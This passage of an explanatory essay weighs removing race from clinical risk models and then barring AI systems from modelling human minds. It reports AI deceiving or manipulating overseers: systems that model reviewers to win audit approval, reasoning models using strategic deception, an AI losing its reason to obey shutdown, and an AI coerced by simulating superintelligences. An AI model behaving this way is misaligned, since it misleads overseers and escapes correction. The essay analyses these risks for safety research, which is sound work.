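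This makes the breast cancer study harder to interpret. Kerlikowske and colleagues set their risk categories by percentiles, so that about a fifth of women were flagged, and they say their study doesn't address which thresholds are best. Without knowing the level of risk at which the benefits and harms of extra scans balance, we can't tell whether the Black women who were no longer flagged were close to that level.

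Many decisions can change while the average outcome stays about the same. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a feverish child. The newer version drops race and adds the length of the fever and any past urinary infection. It changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no catheter to catheter, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly the other way. With either version, the expected value of the outcomes, based on the costs of tests and treatment, was 0.950 on a scale where higher is better.

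The newer version also caught infections at more similar rates in Black children and other children. It performed almost as well without race, but the designers had also added two new inputs, so the comparison can't show the effect of removing race alone. With fewer than 300 children, it could also miss a modest difference.

### What patient records cannot show

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose two equally large groups both have a 10% risk of a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of cases in the first group and only 60% in the second. The records will show rates of 9% and 6%. A model with race will forecast 9% and 6% and look perfectly calibrated. A model without race will forecast 7.5% for everyone and look miscalibrated, although it is closer to the truth for the second group. More data of the same kind would strengthen the false impression that the model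 with race is well calibrated.

This worry seems small for advanced breast cancer, which pathologists confirm, and serious for hospital admissions. In a well-known case, a commercial algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reanalysed synthetic data based on the original records and found that training on a measure of health instead of cost substantially reduced the gap. Manski quotes researchers who studied such cases and concluded that an algorithm trained to predict the wrong target will be biased whichever inputs it uses, so removing race would not have fixed this one.

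Treatment can also hide whether a forecast was right. If a model correctly gives a patient group a 20% risk and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it, the recorded rate will be 10%. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can therefore seem to overestimate risk. If doctors treat one racial group more readily than another, the model will seem miscalibrated by race even when it isn't.

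Patient records also omit people who stay away. Suppose the typical person gains 250 dollars from screening, as someone with a 5% risk of diabetes would in the example above. If using race deterred even one person in 160 from being screened, the loss would outweigh the average gain of 1.50 dollars from using it. Leaving race out could also damage trust if patients learned that their doctors had ignored something relevant to their health. To measure either effect, researchers would have to compare how many patients return to clinics that use race and to similar clinics that don't.

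## Arguments about barring an AI from modelling minds

Researchers have compared medical risk models with and without race, but nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for an AI barred from modelling minds. There also appears to be no published way to build an exclusion that a self-modifying AI would keep, a gap that Yudkowsky noted in 2015. Recent experiments on language models address parts of the problem, but most of the evidence consists of arguments.

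### When a model of a person might be a person

The case for a ban goes back to Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), which compares predicting people with predicting planets. Early astronomers fitted cycles on top of cycles to the planets' paths. Later ones simulated a simplified Uranus moving under gravity, accurately enough that the real planet's small departures from their predictions revealed Neptune. Yudkowsky expects the most accurate predictions of people to come from simulation too. A good enough simulation of him, asked whether it was conscious, would say yes for much the same reasons that he does. It might therefore be a person, in which case an AI that deleted it when its predictions failed would have killed someone.

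The numbers could be very large, because an AI may consider many hypotheses about each human. A thousand hypotheses for each of eight billion people would make eight trillion.

An obvious objection is that an efficient AI would work with probabilities over people's possible traits instead of simulating one exact person after another. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on an AI safety wiki, accepts that this is possible but points out that such a model might still contain enough of the computations that make someone a person to be a person itself, though not necessarily the same person as the human it describes.

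The article's case that accurate models could be people is good, but its case that ordinary tasks require such models is weaker. In the household example, the rule about the evening lights predicts the kettle as well as any simulation of the nurse could. A simulation would help much more with predicting what she would say in a long conversation, so the danger depends on what people ask an AI to predict. According to the article, modelling minds can help even with mundane tasks, such as working out what the writer of a toaster oven's instructions meant, but a crude model of the writer would probably be enough for that.

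### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that screens each hypothesis before the AI runs it and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Designers can combine several tests by letting the AI run any program that at least one of them clears, but a single faulty test then makes the whole combination unsafe. If eight trillion hypotheses were people, a test that wrongly cleared one in a million of them would let the AI run eight million people.

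No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and a perfect test for persons may be impossible for similar reasons. A one-sided test avoids this difficulty because it can always return "don't know". But such a test can be safe and still useless, like the example in Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* of a test that clears only rocks. A useful test has to clear enough programs to build a capable AI, including some that predict people acceptably.

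A stricter test removes hypotheses and adds none, so the best permitted hypothesis can only stay as good or get worse. Suppose the household program has no evening meter readings and can guess the nurse's shifts only by modelling her, with more detailed models guessing better:

| Most detailed model the test clears | Extra loss per morning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 nats |
| Guesses her shift correctly 75% of the time | 0.29 nats |
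| Guesses her shift correctly 90% of the time | 0.15 nats |
| Always guesses correctly | 0 |

If designers don't know how detailed a model of a mind can be before it becomes a person, they have to set the limit well below that point. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from their ignorance, and a better understanding of consciousness would recover it.

Designers can't safely approve whole families of programs. Even a simulation of gravity in a solar system could in principle run a person, because a large enough system of moving bodies could act as a computer. Arbital also warns that when designers block the obvious ways of modelling people, the next best way is unusually likely to be conscious, and might even be a disguised but otherwise ordinary simulation of a person.

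The theorems on misspecified learning support this warning. If the test missed one disguised simulation that predicted much better than the harmless models, even a prior of one in a million would keep its weight low for only a few weeks, as with the nurse hypothesis. A low average error rate is therefore little reassurance, because updating shifts weight towards accurate hypotheses, and the test's worst mistakes are likely to be among them.

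Testing whether a program is conscious could itself create a person, because the simplest way to find out whether the program would call itself conscious is to run it. Designers also can't simply ask an AI what philosophers would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, since the AI might simulate the philosophers.

In the comments on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the problem was so hard. He thought an AI could learn roughly which computations people would object to, then avoid the doubtful ones or ask about them. He thought a primitive understanding of their views would be enough to rule out the worst offences. Yudkowsky replied that applying those views correctly to computer programs might take a much deeper understanding, which the AI couldn't acquire safely. Christiano's proposal seems better for obvious cases, such as a request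 to simulate a particular person in full, than for disguised ones.

### Barring the simulation but keeping the hypothesis

One reader of *Nonperson Predicates* asked whether an AI would still be Bayesian after losing part of its hypothesis space. Yudkowsky answered that an agent with only two hypotheses can be Bayesian, and that the better question was whether it would predict well. Another commenter, Psy-Kosh, suggested banning detailed simulations but letting the AI reason abstractly about the same hypotheses. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important.

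A program can often learn something about a hypothesis's predictions without simulating anything, just as a person can know that about half of a million coin flips will be heads. Suppose the program works out by abstract reasoning that a full simulation of the nurse would give a fixed probability, somewhere between 80% and 95%, that the kettle goes on after an early night. The kettle then goes on after nine of the next ten early nights. The odds of the nurse hypothesis against a constant forecast of 50% rise by a factor of between 27 and 40. The program learns nearly as much as it would have from the simulation.

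Unlike a prior of zero, this ban leaves the true hypothesis in the permitted class. The loss depends on how precisely the program can work out what the simulation would have predicted without running it. This is easy for a kettle, but there may be no shortcut for a conversation. The abstract reasoning would also have to pass the nonperson test, since it could become detailed enough to be a person. The ban does little to prevent manipulation, because an AI can exploit someone's likely reaction regardless of how it predicted that reaction.

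### Working without detailed models of people

Designers could approve a few kinds of model in advance instead of testing every model. A behaviorist genie is an AI that carries out tasks but represents minds only with an approved class of crude models. It could still be extremely good at engineering. One design would detect when a problem was starting to involve minds and switch to the approved models. This works only if the AI detects every case in which it models a person, or anything that people partly influence, such as traffic. Another design would have fixed abilities, chosen so that it was never much good at modelling people.

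*Thoughts on Human Models* makes the broader case for building AI systems that don't model humans. One of its arguments is that an audit is less informative when the system has modelled the reviewers. Suppose half of a system's transit designs are good, and reviewers like 90% of the good ones. If they like 30% of the bad ones, their approval raises the chance that a design is good to 75%. If the system knows their tastes so well that they like 80% of the bad ones, their approval raises that chance only to 53%.

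Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the risk that an AI will fool its designers. Designers who keep rejecting and repairing systems until one passes may end up with one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the designers change the system. They also worry about bugs, since a sign error in an AI's goal would probably do more harm if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. And if an AI cares about people, someone can threaten those people to get what they want from it.

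Garrabrant later gave a different reason, which he considers stronger. He thinks overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he sees little hope that they could tell whether it is modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. Overseers could at least check whether an AI was obeying a ban on all human models.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a ban on modelling minds would also rule out a valuable kind of oversight. When people check how an AI reasons, the AI is likely to learn about them while satisfying their checks. As the off-switch game showed, a ban could also remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command.

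Shah also thinks the loss of usefulness would be too great. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, and choosing what people want from everything an AI could do takes vastly more. An AI that has those bits and interprets them correctly already understands people well. Competing developers would be unlikely to give that up. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this, including that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use.

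The two sides do agree on some points. Shah accepts that AI can do some scientific work without modelling people, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also came to accept that feedback on an AI's reasoning conveys more about people than feedback on its results does. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether oversight of an AI that models people can work.

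The objection that an AI barred from modelling minds would be less useful seems right for general assistants, but it is much weaker for an AI that predicts protein shapes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites a finding by van Duijn and colleagues that training language models to follow instructions improved their theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Van Duijn's team suggests that this training rewards cooperative communication.

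### The basement problem

A ban on modelling something also has to cover anything that would serve the same function. Suppose the basement in Yudkowsky's example contains a boiler that works on half the days. When it works, the radiators upstairs are warm 90% of the time, and when it doesn't, 10% of the time. The hot tap behaves the same way, and the boiler is the only connection between the tap and the radiators.

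An AI that knows about the boiler sees warm radiators and concludes that the boiler is 90% likely to be working. It forecasts hot water with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An AI that can't represent the boiler can learn the same 82% as a direct rule about radiators and taps. Using that rule lowers its log loss by 0.22 nats a day compared with forecasting 50%.

With ten such clues around the house, a full table of rules would need 1,024 entries. The AI can do equally well by counting the positive clues, because the count contains everything the clues reveal about the boiler. Each positive clue multiplies the odds that the boiler is working by nine, and each negative clue divides them by nine. The count therefore encodes a probability that the boiler is working, even though the AI uses it only to predict things upstairs. As with mixtures that imitate an excluded hypothesis, the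 AI does this without using a forbidden model.

Designers can prevent this only by forbidding the AI to connect the clues with one another. Its forecasts for the tap then get worse by 0.22 nats a day with one other clue, and by close to 0.37 with many. A strict ban on modelling the basement therefore also makes the AI worse at predicting the rest of the house, which the ban was not meant to hide.

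The count, like the rule about the evening lights, defeats the purpose of a ban meant to keep something secret, but not of one meant to avoid creating a person. If the basement held a person, though, the AI would need a more detailed summary to predict more of that person's behaviour, and at some point the summary might itself be a detailed model of a person.

### Experiments on connected facts

Language models can fill in missing facts in much this way. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. Removing the name had not removed the information, because a few distances are enough to fix a point on a map.

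Deleting a fact after training has the same problem. If a model forgets that Ann is Ben's mother but remembers that Ann is the mother of Ben's full sister, it can work out the missing fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested deletion methods on invented family relationships and biographies. No method could remove even one fact and the means of deducing it while keeping the model useful. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also deleted selected supporting facts. Their models forgot much more thoroughly and stayed useful. This is encouraging for single facts, but far more facts support a general understanding of people.

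Other researchers have interfered with theory of mind directly. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes disabling the parts of language models that seemed most important for it. This also harmed the models' grasp of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and their ability to track objects and their states. The effect on other abilities was less consistent. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly altered its theory of mind, and also disrupted activity it needs to reason about context.

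These results suggest that theory of mind shares mechanisms with other abilities, so it would be hard to remove without harming them. They are weaker evidence about an AI that never learned to model minds, since it might have developed those abilities differently.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) examines whether safety training that discourages a model from claiming to be conscious also weakens its theory of mind, and the title indicates that it need not. A model can therefore stop attributing a mind to itself and still model other people's, so such training is not a substitute for barring it from modelling minds.

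Designers who want an AI to model minds only crudely now have to work against what language models ordinarily learn. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether language models could act on what they and others know, instead of just describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, but more recent ones matched humans at modelling what others know. Models that reason step by step also readily used strategic deception.

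### Unseen aliens and visible people

The basement is costly to exclude because it affects so much of the house. Aliens that nobody has ever detected should be much cheaper. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes that early AIs not think about alien civilizations at all, for fear that an AI might:

- simulate a hostile superintelligence that then takes control of it;
- come to believe that it is living in a simulation run by aliens;
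- give in to blackmail from a superintelligence that it has only imagined;
- create conscious aliens by modelling them.

According to the article, no known task requires an AI to think about minds, unless people intend it to act entirely on its own authority.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the worry about simulations. Suppose a superintelligence runs 999 simulated copies of an AI, all with the same experiences as the original. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it concludes that it is 99.9% likely to be in a simulation. An AI built to do what its programmers want might then obey whatever "programmers" the superintelligence put in the simulation.

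Christiano replied that an AI should learn not to reason this way. If it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation where something strange is about to happen, and nothing strange happens, that belief loses 11.5 nats. A rival hypothesis that predicted an ordinary day would overtake it after two such failures, even starting at odds of a million to one against. Another participant answered that the superintelligence might really run the simulations, in which case the belief wouldn't be a mistake for experience to correct. Until something strange happens, a perfect simulation looks exactly like the ordinary world, so no observation changes the odds between them.

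The exclusion also does little harm to the AI's predictions, because removing a hypothesis adds no log loss if a permitted one makes identical predictions. If aliens exist but have had no visible effect on Earth, an AI that never considers them will forecast the weather just as well. It would do worse only on a few questions, such as why we see no aliens. Letting the AI believe it might be in a simulation, but making it act as if it couldn't be, would give less protection because it could still model the superintelligence.

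A ban on modelling certain minds can be hard to enforce even if it does little harm to an AI's predictions. Christiano thought it futile to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. Language models are also trained on science fiction, and some idea of how aliens think helps to predict the next line of a story about them. A crude idea is probably enough, because the story's author only imagined the aliens.

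People leave traces in nearly everything an AI might observe, including roads, prices, electricity use and all written text. A strict ban on modelling people would make many ordinary forecasts worse, while a loose one would let the AI infer a lot about people from those traces.

### Predicting people who respond

The nurse boils her kettle regardless of what the battery does, but crude statistics work much less well for people who respond to the AI. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI is trying to match, and its designers permit only hypotheses in which the opponent shows heads with some fixed probability. Each round, the AI shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie.

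An opponent who understands how the AI forecasts can always show the side the AI doesn't pick. The opponent's record then runs tails, heads, tails, heads, so the AI's forecast stays near 50%, which matches the overall frequency. The AI expects to win about half the rounds but loses every one. If it ignored its forecasts and tossed a fair coin, it would win half of them on average. Randomizing is a sensible safeguard in contests like this for an AI that can't model its opponents.

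The AI could do better if its permitted class included the opponent's real strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, in a game repeated forever, players who act on their beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem.

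*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the permitted strategies cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, the best response is another strategy of the same kind. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

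Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a fuller solution. Their class contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs about the class. It depends on a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. For example, a program that outputs heads or tails might query the oracle about which output is more likely and then produce the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. A computer can approximate such an oracle more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any given time.

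A ban on detailed models of minds would remove the guarantee that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem provides. If the permitted class contains only opponents too simple to model the AI, any opponent who does model it is outside the class. The AI might still predict that opponent well enough, but the theorem would no longer give a reason to expect it.

Some proposals would also stop the AI from modelling itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can recognize that the copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates. An AI without a model of itself would have to learn from past rounds that the two always choose alike. If both had always defected, those rounds would not show what happens when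 they cooperate.
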